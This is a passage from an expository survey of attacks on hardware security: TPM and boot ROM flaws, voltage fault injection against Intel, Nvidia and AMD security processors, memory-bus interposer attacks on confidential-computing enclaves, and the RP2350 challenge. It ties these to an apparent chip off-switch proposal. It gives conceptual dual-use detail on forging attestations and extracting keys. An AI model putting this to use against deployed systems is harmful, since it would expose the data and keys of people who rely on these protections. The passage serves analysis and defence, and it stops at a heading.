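Manufacturers could repair some of these flaws in devices they had already sold. Intel learned of the leak in its firmware TPM in February 2019, traced it to an outdated copy of its own cryptographic library, and released new firmware that November. For Foreshadow, it issued new microcode, the low-level instructions that control how a processor works. Most operating systems also needed updates. The discoverers were still evaluating these repairs when they published, but had found no problems.

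ROCA was harder to fix because an update could only change how a chip made new keys. Existing keys stayed weak, so their owners had to replace them wherever they were in use. Infineon had about eight months' warning. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) report in *ROCA* that companies including Microsoft, Google, HP and Lenovo had updates ready when the researchers announced the flaw. Owners without an update could generate a key on an ordinary computer and load it into the chip, because the flaw affected how the chip generated keys but not how it used them.

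In September 2019, Moghimi and colleagues confirmed that a revised TPM STMicroelectronics had sent them resisted their attack. Infineon had a working fix for its signature code by July 2024, three months after hearing from Roche, but he says that most security chips can't receive a new library after they leave the factory. Yubico had already been replacing Infineon's library with its own and began shipping YubiKeys with the new code in May 2024. Older YubiKeys can't be updated, so they will remain vulnerable.

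The same is true of usbliter8, a flaw in Apple's chips that the security company Paradigm Shift published in June 2026. It affects the A12 and A13 chips in iPhones and the related S4 and S5 chips. A device with one of these chips starts by running the boot ROM, a small program that Apple builds permanently into the silicon. The boot ROM checks the software that loads next. *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the attack combines a fault in the chip's Synopsys-designed USB controller with a mistake in how the boot ROM sets up the chip's memory protection.

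An attacker needs the device in hand, a special recovery mode, and a small microcontroller board. According to 9to5Mac, the attacker can then run code before iOS loads and start a modified version of Apple's software without a valid signature. The attack bypasses the signature check but did not reach the keys in the Secure Enclave, so passcodes and encrypted user data remain protected. Paradigm Shift warned that control of the boot process opens more ways to attack the enclave, but it has not demonstrated one.

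CyberInsider's *Unpatchable BootROM exploit for Apple A12 A13 chips now public* reports that Paradigm Shift told Apple about the flaw before publishing it. The warning couldn't help existing owners, because no software update can change the boot ROM. The attack doesn't work on Apple's A14 and later chips, which set up the memory protection correctly, so buying a newer device is the most effective remedy.

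Security Affairs' *usbliter8 Brings Unpatchable BootROM Exploit to Apple A12 and A13 Devices* compares the flaw to checkm8, an earlier boot ROM flaw published in 2019 that affected every generation from the A5 to the A11. Together, the two flaws permanently expose the startup process of nine consecutive generations of Apple's chips.

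## Fault injection against built-in security processors, 2019 to 2023

Building a TPM or enclave into the main chip removes the wires that attackers had used to listen in or trigger a reset. But the chip still gets its power from a voltage regulator on the circuit board, which anyone who opens the case can reach. The security processor also relies on startup code that is the same in every chip of its generation. Between 2019 and 2023, researchers disturbed the power supply of Intel, Nvidia and AMD processors to corrupt computations inside enclaves or get past checks in the startup code.

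A processor works correctly only within a certain range of voltages, which depends on how fast it is running. Manufacturers keep the voltage low because, as Murdock, Oswald and colleagues explain in *Plundervolt*, the power P that a chip uses for computing grows with its clock frequency f and the square of its voltage V:

P ∝ f × V²

Lowering the voltage by 10% at the same speed therefore saves about 19% of that power. If the voltage falls slightly too far, some calculations come out wrong, and if it falls further, the computer crashes.

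### Lowering the voltage from software

Lowering a processor's voltage reduces heat and saves power, and Intel's processors had an undocumented way for the operating system to do this. In 2019 Murdock and colleagues used it to attack Intel's SGX enclaves. The attacker needed full control of the operating system, which SGX is meant to withstand, but no physical access to the computer. All the cores in the processors they tested shared one voltage supply, so software on one core could disturb an enclave running on another.

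SGX already protected against errors in memory. It encrypts and authenticates whatever an enclave writes there, and a changed bit halts the whole system. Plundervolt caused errors inside the processor, before the results reached memory, so SGX encrypted and authenticated the wrong results like any others.

Additions and subtractions were still correct, but multiplications and the processor's built-in instructions for AES, a common encryption method, sometimes gave wrong results. A single wrong result can be enough to reveal an RSA key. To save time, software often computes an RSA signature separately for each of the key's two secret primes and then combines the halves. If one half is wrong, the signature is correct for one prime but not the other, and simple arithmetic with the public key reveals both. Murdock and colleagues recovered complete RSA and AES keys with very little computing.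 They also made correctly written programs read and write the wrong memory locations.

All nine SGX processors tested were vulnerable. The voltage at which errors began differed even between chips of the same model, and it can change as a chip ages, so Intel would have found it hard to set a single safe minimum voltage for all chips.

The researchers reported the attack to Intel in June 2019, and The Hacker News (2019) reported that Intel released updates that December. The updates let computer manufacturers disable the voltage control and changed SGX's attestation so that a remote party could check whether a computer still had the control enabled. Murdock and colleagues had recommended disabling it but considered this an ad hoc remedy, because other power controls might allow the same attack. They also warned that someone with physical access could send commands directly to the voltage regulator.

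### Physical access reopens the attack

*VoltPillager* (Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues, 2020), by some of the same researchers, describes a small circuit board that costs about $30 to build and sends its own commands to the voltage regulator. The regulator carried out the commands because it had no way to check where they came from. Intel's updates didn't stop the attack because it didn't use the control they disabled.

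The researchers recovered RSA keys from enclaves, including one in an unmodified Microsoft sample program. They also found that a voltage drop could delay a memory write, so that a program used an old value and wrote past the end of its own data. They ruined one motherboard by accidentally short-circuiting it. Chen and colleagues thought similar attacks might work on a locked computer with an encrypted disk, but the attacker would have to open the case without cutting the power and then disturb the right program without crashing the machine.

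Encrypting the traffic to a TPM defeats simple listening, but authenticating the commands to the regulator wouldn't defeat this attack, because whoever holds the chip controls its power supply. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker could bypass the regulator's controls or replace the regulator altogether.

Intel learned of VoltPillager in March 2020 and replied in May that "opening the case and tampering of internal hardware" was outside SGX's threat model, the list of attacks a product is designed to resist. It planned no further action. Murdock and colleagues had described physical access as within that threat model, and many researchers had assumed the same. Microsoft told its cloud customers that SGX protected their data from "malicious and insider threats".

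Intel's choice of which attacks its products resist means that customers still have to trust a cloud company's staff, who can open its servers whenever they like. SGX was supposed to make that trust unnecessary. On the attack's website, Chen and colleagues wrote that Intel was unlikely to fix the problem, even in new processors. They advised customers who didn't trust their cloud provider to use software defenses such as running calculations more than once.

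### A factory test program in a car chip

An attacker can also target a chip as it starts, and after a failed attempt need only restart it to try again. Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) describe such an attack on Nvidia's Tegra X2 in *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*. Nvidia used the chip in driving computers for Tesla cars, and Mercedes-Benz used it in its infotainment systems. The researchers, most of them at the Technical University of Berlin, attacked a development kit, not a car.

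The Tegra X2's boot ROM contains a hidden program for testing chips at the factory. This program runs any code sent to it without checking a signature, and Nvidia disables it in finished products by setting fuses in the chip. Bittner and colleagues briefly lowered the voltage during startup to make the chip misread its own status and start the test program, so they didn't have to defeat the signature check.

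The first successes came after about eight hours of automated attempts. Once the researchers knew what worked, they could open the test program in less than ten seconds, and usually less than two. They copied the entire boot ROM and the keys for decrypting later startup software. They could also run their own code with the chip's highest privileges.

This access lasted only until the next restart, but a device hidden inside the product could repeat the attack each time. The group Team Xecuter had already made such a device for the Nintendo Switch, which uses the earlier Tegra X1. Bittner and colleagues warned that an attacker with this much control over a self-driving system could change how a car reacts to people in its path.

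Nvidia reproduced the attack, confirmed that it affected the Tegra X2 and earlier chips, and said that all newer Tegra chips contained countermeasures. For products already designed around the X2, it suggested using tough resin and metal shields to make the power supply harder to reach. Bittner and colleagues thought this would make the attack more laborious, but noted that an attacker interested in a single device could move the chip to a board of their own design.

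Smartcard makers had been defending their products against fault injection since around 2000. Leaked source code showed that Nvidia had included most of the usual software defenses in a revised version of the Tegra X1. Bittner and colleagues found that the Tegra X2 lacked them, so Nvidia apparently knew about the defenses but hadn't used them in every chip.

### One check on three generations of AMD processors

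The AMD Secure Processor, which runs AMD's firmware TPM, also protects customers who rent virtual machines from cloud companies. Each virtual machine behaves like a separate computer, although many share one server. AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) encrypts each virtual machine's memory under a different key, which only the Secure Processor can use. AMD said this would keep out even an "administrator with malicious intentions".

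The security processor first runs its boot ROM, which reads AMD's public key from the flash chip on the circuit board. The boot ROM compares the key's hash with one built into the silicon and, if they match, uses the key to check the next piece of software. Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, put their own public key on the flash chip and disturbed the security processor's voltage until it accepted the key. The processor then ran software they had signed.

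This is a shared-cause failure, in which a single flaw or event defeats many supposedly separate protections at once. Memory encryption, attestation and the rules about who could inspect a virtual machine all depended on software that this one comparison protected.

The attack worked on one server processor from each of the three generations that had SEV at the time, Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3. The researchers spent about $42, most of it on a small microcontroller board. For each processor, the first success took about half an hour of manual work and less than six hours of automatic attempts.

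After that, only one or two attempts in a thousand worked, even with the best settings. But the equipment could restart the chip and try again about 1,100 times an hour, so the average time to success ranged from 13.5 minutes on the Zen 1 processor to 46.5 minutes on the Zen 3. The time any single attack would take was hard to predict.

A dishonest employee of a cloud company could use the attack to install altered software on a server's security processor and then decrypt the virtual machines running there. The equipment was small enough to fit inside an ordinary server. Attestation wouldn't expose the change, because it measures the customer's virtual machine, not the altered software that signs the report.

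### Keys that work far from the chip

Buhren and Krachenfels also extracted attestation keys, which AMD calls endorsement keys. As proof, they signed the title of their paper with the keys and published the signatures, which anyone could check against public keys on AMD's servers.

An attacker with one of these keys does not need physical access to the target server. They can buy an AMD server processor, extract its attestation key at home, and use that key to sign false reports about machines elsewhere. Cloud companies regularly move virtual machines between servers, and on newer systems a small helper program can manage the move. An attacker with access to the cloud company's management software can use a false report to persuade a customer to trust a malicious helper, which then receives the key to the customer's memory.

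Older versions of SEV made this somewhat harder. The stolen key had to come from a processor of the same generation as the target, and it might also need a signature from the cloud company. But a system administrator could obtain that signature as a routine part of adding a server.

Unlike Intel's anonymous SGX attestations, AMD's identify the individual chip. This helps only if the customer knows which chips the cloud company owns. Otherwise the customer can't tell whether an attestation came from a chip in the data center or from a genuine AMD chip that an attacker has.

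AMD told reporters that the attack was not remote and had little practical importance because it required physical access to a server, according to TechRadar's *Researchers contradict AMD claims that SEV keys can't be extracted remotely*. Windows Central's *AMD and researchers spar over shocking attack's real-world dangers* reports Buhren's reply that nobody had to tamper with a machine in the data center. Extracting a key does require physical access to a chip, but it need not be the customer's chip. AMD had acknowledged the findings privately but gave the researchers no official statement.

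### How version-bound keys failed

AMD had already tried to limit the damage from stolen attestation keys. In 2019 researchers had extracted keys from first-generation processors through a flaw in the security processor's software. Each chip's key was permanent and AMD couldn't revoke it, so the stolen keys still worked after AMD fixed the software. AMD's newer version of SEV therefore gave each chip a different attestation key for each version of its software.

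The chip derives these keys from a chain of secrets. In simplified form, with only one piece of software to keep track of, the secret for version v is

s(v) = H(s(v + 1))

H is again a hash function, which nobody can practically reverse. The chain starts from s(255), which the chip derives from a secret in its fuses, and each lower secret is the hash of the one above it. Suppose an attacker exploits a flaw in version 5 and steals s(5). They can hash it to get s(4), s(3) and so on, but they can't get s(6). AMD fixes the flaw in version 6, and customers then refuse attestations from older versions.

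The scheme works only if the software's version number is correct. Normally AMD's signature guarantees this, because changing the number makes the signature invalid. But Buhren and Krachenfels had made the chip accept their own signatures, so they could label their program as version 255. The chip then gave the program the secrets for the highest version, which let them calculate the attestation keys for every version, including versions AMD hadn't written yet.

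AMD had planned for mistakes in its software, which it could correct in a later version. The attack needed no such mistake, so no later version was safe. Buhren and Krachenfels proposed deriving the secrets from a hash of the software instead of its version number. An attacker's program would then receive only secrets derived from its own hash, which it couldn't use to impersonate AMD's software. However, every update would change the attestation key, even an update unrelated to security.

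### Everything inside a firmware TPM

In 2023 Jacob and colleagues used the same weakness against the firmware TPM in AMD's laptop and desktop processors. They extracted enough from the security processor to derive the keys to the TPM's permanent data, then decrypted the data. This gave them access to everything the TPM protected, whatever conditions the owner had set for releasing it.

The equipment cost just under $200, more than half of it for probes that made soldering unnecessary. With some experience, the researchers could complete the attack on an unfamiliar device in two to three hours. They demonstrated it on a Lenovo laptop and on an ASRock desktop board with two different processors.

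Each chip has its own secret, so an attacker has to open every computer. At two to three hours each, one workbench would take about 2.3 to 3.4 years to attack 10,000 computers, though a batch of identical models would probably go faster. Once the attacker has a chip's secret, they never have to disturb its voltage again and can copy the flash chip and decrypt the TPM's current contents in about 15 minutes. Jacob and colleagues point out that someone could extract the secret before a new laptop reaches its owner and return for the data later.

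Zen 1 and Zen+ processors are more vulnerable because a flaw in their boot ROM lets an attacker take over the security processor without any voltage equipment, and no update can correct it. Jacob and colleagues didn't complete the attack on their firmware TPM, because it stores its data in a different format, but they expected the remaining work to be straightforward.

### A PIN that is checked and a PIN that encrypts

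With BitLocker's default settings, the attack gave the researchers the disk's master key. If the owner has set a PIN, an attacker who opens the TPM's seal still has to find the PIN, because BitLocker uses it to encrypt the master key before the TPM seals it.

The TPM can no longer limit the number of guesses, but BitLocker slows each guess by running the PIN through more than a million rounds of hashing. An attacker with a graphics card can make only about 1,000 guesses a second. Trying all one million six-digit PINs would take about 17 minutes, compared with 19 years when the TPM enforces its limit.

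Many people choose PINs and passwords that are easier to guess than random ones. Jacob and colleagues estimated how long typical choices would last:

| PIN or password | After an attack on the firmware TPM | With an intact discrete TPM |
|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 0.5 seconds | 3.5 days |
| 10 digits | 33 seconds | 7.3 months |
| 10 characters | 34 minutes | 41 years |
| 20 characters | 2.1 years | 1.3 million years |

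A long password therefore still offers real protection, but a numeric PIN offers almost none. Windows users have to change one advanced setting before they can use a PIN at all, and another before it can include letters.

The Linux tool systemd-cryptenroll also asked for a PIN, but it relied entirely on the TPM to check the PIN and didn't use it to encrypt anything. An attacker who decrypted the TPM's contents could therefore get the secret that unlocks the disk without knowing the PIN. Jacob and colleagues suggested using the PIN in the encryption as well, and the tool's maintainers quickly got in touch to discuss a solution.

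The license in Petrie's off-switch proposal is closer to the PIN in the Linux tool, since the chip checks it but doesn't need it to decrypt anything.

Jacob and colleagues concluded that a firmware TPM is arguably safer than a discrete one for BitLocker without a PIN, since listening to a discrete TPM's wires is easier than their attack. For most other purposes they preferred discrete TPMs, because they knew of no attack that had exposed everything inside one, although Tarnovsky had said he could reach every key on the Infineon chip he attacked.

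### What manufacturers changed

AMD's *fTPM Voltage Fault Injection*, a security notice from August 2023, rated the problem high severity and listed Ryzen, Athlon and Threadripper processors as affected. AMD said that physical attacks were outside these products' threat model and offered no fix for the chips themselves. It thought computers with a separate security controller on the board might be able to block the attack, and asked manufacturers to investigate that option.

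AMD also argued, much as Infineon had about Tarnovsky's attack, that the method worked only on individual computers and required prolonged access. That isn't true of the attestation keys from AMD's server chips.

Earlier that year, AMD had told Tom's Hardware that it was developing hardware protections to limit such attacks in future products (*AMD TPM Exploit*). Intel had already added circuits to detect sudden voltage changes in the security processor that runs its firmware TPM. Tom's Hardware reported that Intel's design prevents attacks of this kind, a stronger claim than that of Jacob and colleagues, who described the circuits as a notable development but didn't test them.

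Buhren and Krachenfels thought voltage detectors were promising, but warned that any particular detector might miss some harmful disturbances. Moving the regulator into the chip wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because an attacker can also cause errors with electromagnetic pulses. They recommended repeating important checks in software as well, which makes an attack less likely to succeed and can help against other kinds of fault injection.

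AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes another way an attacker with physical access might run their own code on AMD's security processor. It affects several generations of server processors, including some newer than Zen 3, up to the EPYC 9005 series. AMD hasn't said whether the method involves fault injection. It still considered the attack outside its threat model, but this time it released updates for the affected processors before publishing the notice in August 2026.

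## Attacks on enclave memory in servers, 2024 to 2026

A server keeps most of the data it is working on in memory modules, small circuit boards that plug into slots near the processor. Anyone who can open the case can fit a device called an interposer between a module and its slot, and everything sent between the processor and that module then passes through the interposer. In 2025 and 2026, researchers used cheap interposers to defeat the enclaves in Intel's and AMD's server processors.

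These enclaves are the basis of confidential computing, which cloud companies sell to customers who don't want the companies to see their data. Encryption has long protected data on disks and networks, but a computer normally has to decrypt data before computing on it. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) explains that a cloud provider such as Microsoft runs the chip, a processor maker such as Intel secures it, and the customer controls the data. The processor encrypts data on its way to memory and decrypts it on the way back, so the provider's staff should find only ciphertext (encrypted data) in the memory modules.

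Intel's SGX protects individual programs in this way. Intel's newer Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. SEV-SNP is the current form of the system that Buhren and Krachenfels attacked in 2021. The uses listed in heise online's *BadRAM* include electronic patient records and the passkeys that Google's Chrome copies between devices. Customers also want to train and run AI models on confidential data, and Nvidia has extended the protection to its GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing.

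### Two choices made for speed

The PC processors that Plundervolt attacked checked enclave memory strictly but could protect only a small amount of it. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2025), the move to servers raised the limit from 512 MB to 1 TB. Protecting that much memory as strictly would have slowed the servers considerably, so the designers gave up two parts of that protection.

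One was randomness in the encryption. In simplified form, the processor now computes

c = E(K, a, m)

where m is the data, a is the address in memory, K is a secret key and c is the ciphertext. Nothing in the formula changes from one write to the next. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears both times. Someone watching the wires can't read the data but can see when a value comes back.

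This helps an attacker because programs often choose from a short list of known values. Suppose a program calculates a signature using a table of 16 numbers, and a secret determines which one it reads at each step. An attacker who has matched each number to its ciphertext can tell which one the program reads. Each read reveals four bits of the secret, so 64 reads reveal 256 bits. In ECDSA, that secret is the number t, from which the attacker can calculate the private key.

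The usual defense against timing leaks doesn't help here, since the attacker is looking at ciphertext and not at a clock.

The designers also gave up freshness, the assurance that memory holds the latest value written to it. If a program changes an encrypted value from 100 to 0, and an attacker blocks the write or puts the old ciphertext back, the processor will later read 100 and detect no error. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares such memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. Seifert's attack on BitLocker PINs exploited a similar gap by restoring an old count of wrong guesses. A nonce prevents this kind of reuse in an attestation or a license, but the memory encryption in these servers has no equivalent.

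### Two attacks on older memory

In 2024 researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and their colleagues published BadRAM, an attack that tampers with memory modules. It let an attacker feed old ciphertext back to AMD's SEV-SNP and manipulate its attestations. The attack was very complex, according to heise online. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes.

The same team got around those fixes in 2025 with Battering RAM. Their interposer behaves normally until the attacker flips a switch. It then "silently redirects protected addresses to attacker-controlled locations" (researchers' statement, quoted in The Hacker News, 2025), which lets the attacker corrupt the encrypted memory or replay old contents. The attack broke both SGX and SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory, the generation before DDR5. KU Leuven says the module cost less than 50 euros and that an attacker needs only limited physical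 access to the server's motherboard. *Past the Perimeter* (2026), TU Graz's announcement of a talk on both attacks, describes the earlier firmware defenses as defeated.

At almost the same time, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap, which also requires physical access to a server with DDR4 memory but only reads memory traffic. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the researchers built their interposer from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000 and used it to extract an SGX attestation key. The extraction took no more than 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

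At that speed, an attacker with one workbench could extract 10,000 keys in about ten months of continuous work. But they would rarely need so many, because a single key lets them pass off unprotected computers as genuine enclaves, as the keys exposed by Foreshadow did.

WireTap exploited the repeating ciphertext, while Battering RAM exploited the ability to alter or replay memory unnoticed. In The Hacker News (2025), the WireTap researchers called the two attacks "two sides of the same coin" and concluded that SGX and SEV were both easy to break in this way. Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure* argued that WireTap had made an attack drastically cheaper but hadn't fundamentally changed what people understood about SGX's limits.

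### TEE.fail and the current generation

Neither attack worked on newer servers with DDR5 memory, but within weeks the WireTap team and a collaborator had an attack that did, TEE.fail. Intel and AMD published notices about it on October 28, 2025. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Zen 5, AMD's latest generation of server processors.

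The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000 on an interposer and an outdated analyzer, and assembled their equipment with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. It could monitor only one of the server's 16 memory channels, but controlling the operating system let them choose which data went through that channel. A news report that Schneier quotes says the attack takes three minutes, which presumably doesn't include the time needed to build the equipment and prepare the software.

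On Intel's processors, the researchers extracted the key that each machine uses to certify its own attestation keys. They needed to observe only one signing operation, on a fully updated machine that then had Intel's highest trust status. Because SGX and TDX both depend on this key, the researchers could use it to sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer.

AMD added a feature to its Zen 5 processors that hides a virtual machine's ciphertext from other software on the server, but not from someone monitoring the wires. With the feature turned on, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, running inside a protected virtual machine. OpenSSL's code followed good practice by taking the same time for every signature, but this didn't prevent the attack.

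The researchers also looked at services that depended on these enclaves, including BuilderNet, which helps assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. BuilderNet handles millions of dollars a month and uses TDX to keep its operators honest. A dishonest operator with a forged report could have read BuilderNet's secrets and traded ahead of its users undetected.

Secret Network, a blockchain for private contracts whose currency was worth $57 million in total, kept the same master key in an SGX enclave on every computer that validated its transactions. Chuang and colleagues extracted one computer's own private key from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key, without needing to forge an attestation. The master key opened the private data of the whole network, so having many validators gave no protection.

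When they published, there was no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail in a real attack, according to The Hacker News.

### Passing Nvidia's check without touching the GPU

Nvidia's GPU Confidential Computing is supposed to let a customer run an AI model on someone else's GPU without revealing the model or the data. The GPU produces its own attestation, which shows that it is a genuine Nvidia chip with its protections turned on. But software on the server's main processor directs the GPU and handles the customer's data before and after the GPU does, so that software has to run in a protected virtual machine. The customer therefore needs assurance about both the GPU and the virtual machine that controls it.

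Chuang and colleagues provided both attestations for a computer that had neither protection. They forged the report about the virtual machine with the key they had taken from an Intel processor, and for the GPU they presented a real Nvidia attestation from a different computer. They did not have to open a GPU or extract a key from one.

The researchers tried this on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network. One hosted Jupyter notebooks, used for data analysis, and the other was a chat interface for a language model. Both passed the Nvidia check while running with no protection. An operator who did this could read everything a customer sent and return false answers. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* quotes the researchers as explaining that Nvidia's system uses the protected virtual machine as its trust anchor.

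Even if Nvidia had built its GPU well, the customer's assurance also depended on a key in another company's processor. Petrie's security blocks do not rely on anything outside themselves, so in theory they would avoid this dependence.

### Making writes disappear

DDR5 servers were still harder to attack than older ones. TEE.fail could only observe their memory traffic, not alter it, and it had to slow the memory down to do so, which made the attack easier to notice. Battering RAM's method didn't work on DDR5 because the new standard had changed the format of memory commands.

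DDRop, published in September 2026, removed this advantage. The team came from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, and included Moghimi, Oswald and Van Bulck, who had worked on TPM-FAIL, Plundervolt and Foreshadow. Their interposer runs at DDR5's full speed and discards selected writes to memory without alerting the processor, which then reads the old contents as if they were new. The attack works against both SEV-SNP and TDX, the server version of SGX. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that it was the first active interposer attack on DDR5.

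An attacker needs only one visit to install the interposer, which takes minutes. The rest of the attack is done in software and requires control of the operating system and the startup firmware. The parts for each interposer cost $159 when the researchers ordered enough for ten, not counting labor or development.

DDRop did the most damage on TDX. Intel's trusted firmware keeps encrypted tables that determine which memory each virtual machine can reach. It clears a new table by writing empty entries to it. When DDRop discards those writes, the table keeps whatever the attacker left there, and the attacker's virtual machine can reach any address in the server's memory. De Meulemeester and colleagues say this step works every time.

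They used this access to switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the cloud provider's software copy its memory in readable form. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. They then restored the original settings, so the machine kept running and its attestation showed nothing unusual.

In a second demonstration, the attacker started a virtual machine containing a backdoor and replaced the record of its startup software with that of a legitimate virtual machine. Intel's firmware then issued a valid attestation for it. WireTap and TEE.fail extracted keys that worked anywhere. This attack was a bypass, in which the attacker never learned the attestation key and still needed the server containing the interposer. A customer receiving the attestation could not easily tell a bypass from a key extraction, because both produce a valid signature on a false statement.

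Intel also offers a stricter memory mode for TDX, called cryptographic integrity, which is not the default. It stops an attacker from tampering with memory encrypted under someone else's key. The researchers read a victim's memory and turned on debug mode only in the default mode. But the forged startup record works in both modes, because the attacker's virtual machine and the record describing it are encrypted under the same key. A customer whose server uses the stricter mode is better protected against spying on a running virtual machine, but could still send data to a false one.

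### From $170,000 to $159

Interposer attacks on enclaves predate 2025. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020), Lee, Jung and colleagues observed the unencrypted memory addresses a processor requested and used the pattern to learn about an enclave's data. Chuang and colleagues cite that work for an equipment cost of around $170,000 and call such figures vastly overestimated.

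| Attack | Memory | Products broken | What the interposer does | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Redirects memory traffic | Under €50 |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | SGX | Listens | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Listens | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Discards writes | $159 |

TEE.fail's equipment cost less than a 170th of the 2020 figure, and DDRop's parts, at $159, cost about a thousandth. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the attacks were different and the later prices leave out the time of very capable people. DDRop has nine authors at four institutions, and hiring them would cost a thief more than the parts.

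But other attackers with the necessary skills can skip most of that development work. The DDRop team released its circuit diagrams, firmware and attack code, and the Battering RAM and TEE.fail teams also published designs for their interposers.

The $170,000 figure was a poor guide to what an attacker would have to spend because it was the cost of one kind of setup, and others could cost less. Chuang and colleagues saved most of the money by buying old equipment made for other purposes. Nothing in the design of the enclaves had made the attack expensive. Yet people who ran services on enclaves had often argued that physical attacks required costly equipment and a controlled laboratory. Chuang and colleagues cite Secret Network's technical paper as an example. They took the network's master key with equipment that a hobbyist could afford.

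DDR5's new command format similarly stopped Battering RAM's method, but it was an obstacle to active attacks for less than a year. Today's equipment prices are therefore a risky basis for matching an off-switch's defenses to an attacker's budget. The need for physical access has held up better, since all of these attacks still required someone to open a server.

### Whose threat model?

The manufacturers say they never promised to stop physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel said TEE.fail didn't change its earlier statement to the same effect. After Battering RAM, SecurityWeek reported that Intel had urged customers to protect their machines physically and had pointed to a memory encryption feature in some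 Xeon processors that could provide extra protection.

The researchers reply that confidential computing exists to protect data even from the cloud provider, which holds the servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues list people who might get the brief access an attack requires, including technicians, contractors, and anyone who handles a server or its memory modules during delivery. Law enforcement could also compel a provider to grant access. Schneier agrees with the researchers, calling physical access "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

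Rob Stubbs, a reader of Schneier's blog, defended enclaves by arguing that their main benefits are protecting data from malicious software on the same machine and proving which code is running, and that a processor can't easily protect a whole computer from physical attack. That is a fair account of their strengths, but software attacks also continue. *SKYFALL* (2026) describes one that reads data from AMD's protected virtual machines.

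As Chuang and colleagues acknowledge, the manufacturers did state in their technical documents that they excluded physical attacks, but many services ignored the exclusion. Some blockchain networks let anyone with a valid attestation join, so the person with physical access could be a stranger with a server at home. The exclusion is even less acceptable for an off-switch, which has to keep working after someone has stolen the chip.

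Existing machines are difficult to fix. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update could change how its current processors encrypt memory. Programs can add their own protection against repeating ciphertext, but The Hacker News reports that this is likely to be expensive. Encrypting a terabyte of memory without the old compromises still requires research.

Several services have instead begun to check where a server is. Some accept an attestation only if they can confirm the machine is in a secure cloud data center. Others are introducing lists of individual processors they know to be in safe places, and refuse to send secrets to any others. Either check makes a stolen key much less useful to an attacker working at home, but a server attacked by a dishonest technician inside an approved data center would still pass.

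## Redundant protections tested in one chip, 2024 to 2026

Buhren and Krachenfels took over AMD's security processor by corrupting a single comparison, and they recommended repeating important checks. In August 2024 Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small, cheap computers, released a chip that repeats many of its checks, and offered a cash prize to anyone who could break it.

The chip, the RP2350, is a microcontroller, a small processor that runs a single device such as a display or a synthesizer. In *Of Boot Vectors and Double Glitches*, stacksmashing and nsr, two of the people who later broke the chip, call it one of the first generally available microcontrollers with active defenses against fault injection. Its owner can set it to run only software signed with the owner's private key. The chip keeps a hash of the matching public key in antifuses, one-time-programmable memory cells that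 start as 0 and can change permanently to 1. The antifuses also hold security settings and any secret keys.

### What the chip repeats

The RP2350 stores its most important settings in eight copies and treats a setting as on if at least three are on. One of these settings permanently disables debugging, the access that lets a developer's computer read a chip's memory and control its processor. The locks on each page of antifuse memory are stored in three copies, and the chip uses the value that most of them hold. Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) quotes both rules from the chip's datasheet.

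An attacker therefore has to corrupt six of a setting's eight copies to turn it off. If a disturbance had a 1% chance of corrupting each copy, independently of the others, it would corrupt six or more about once in 36 billion attempts.

The chip also makes check reads. When it starts, it reads a known value from the antifuse memory close to when it reads the security settings. If the known value comes back wrong, something has disturbed the memory and the chip shouldn't trust the settings either.

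Four glitch detectors, spread over the silicon, reset the chip when they sense a disturbance. Each contains two small circuits whose outputs should always match, and a disturbance that upsets one of them makes the outputs differ. The detectors are off until the owner enables them.

Finally, a redundancy coprocessor double-checks the main processor's decisions. Raspberry Pi's *Understanding RP2350's security features* (2025) explains that the coprocessor can confirm that a program's steps ran in the right order with none missing, and that a value meant to be true or false is one or the other. If a check fails, the coprocessor halts the chip. It can also add random delays, which should make it harder for an attacker to time a disturbance. The RP2350's boot ROM uses the coprocessor extensively.

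According to IOActive, a security company that later attacked the chip, two independent firms spent months testing the startup process and the glitch detectors before the chip went on sale.

### Five ways in

The rules in Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge at DEF CON 2024* (2024) required entrants to get past the signature check and read a 128-bit secret from the antifuse memory. When nobody claimed the initial $10,000 prize within a month, the company doubled it and extended the deadline to the end of 2024.

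Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* announced four valid entries in January 2025. The company had offered a single prize but paid it in full for each of the four. Hextree, a security team it had commissioned to evaluate the chip, found a fifth attack. Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025) describe all five in *Security through Transparency*. The attacks all require physical access and work independently of one another, and each uses a different kind of equipment.

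### Eight copies with one power supply

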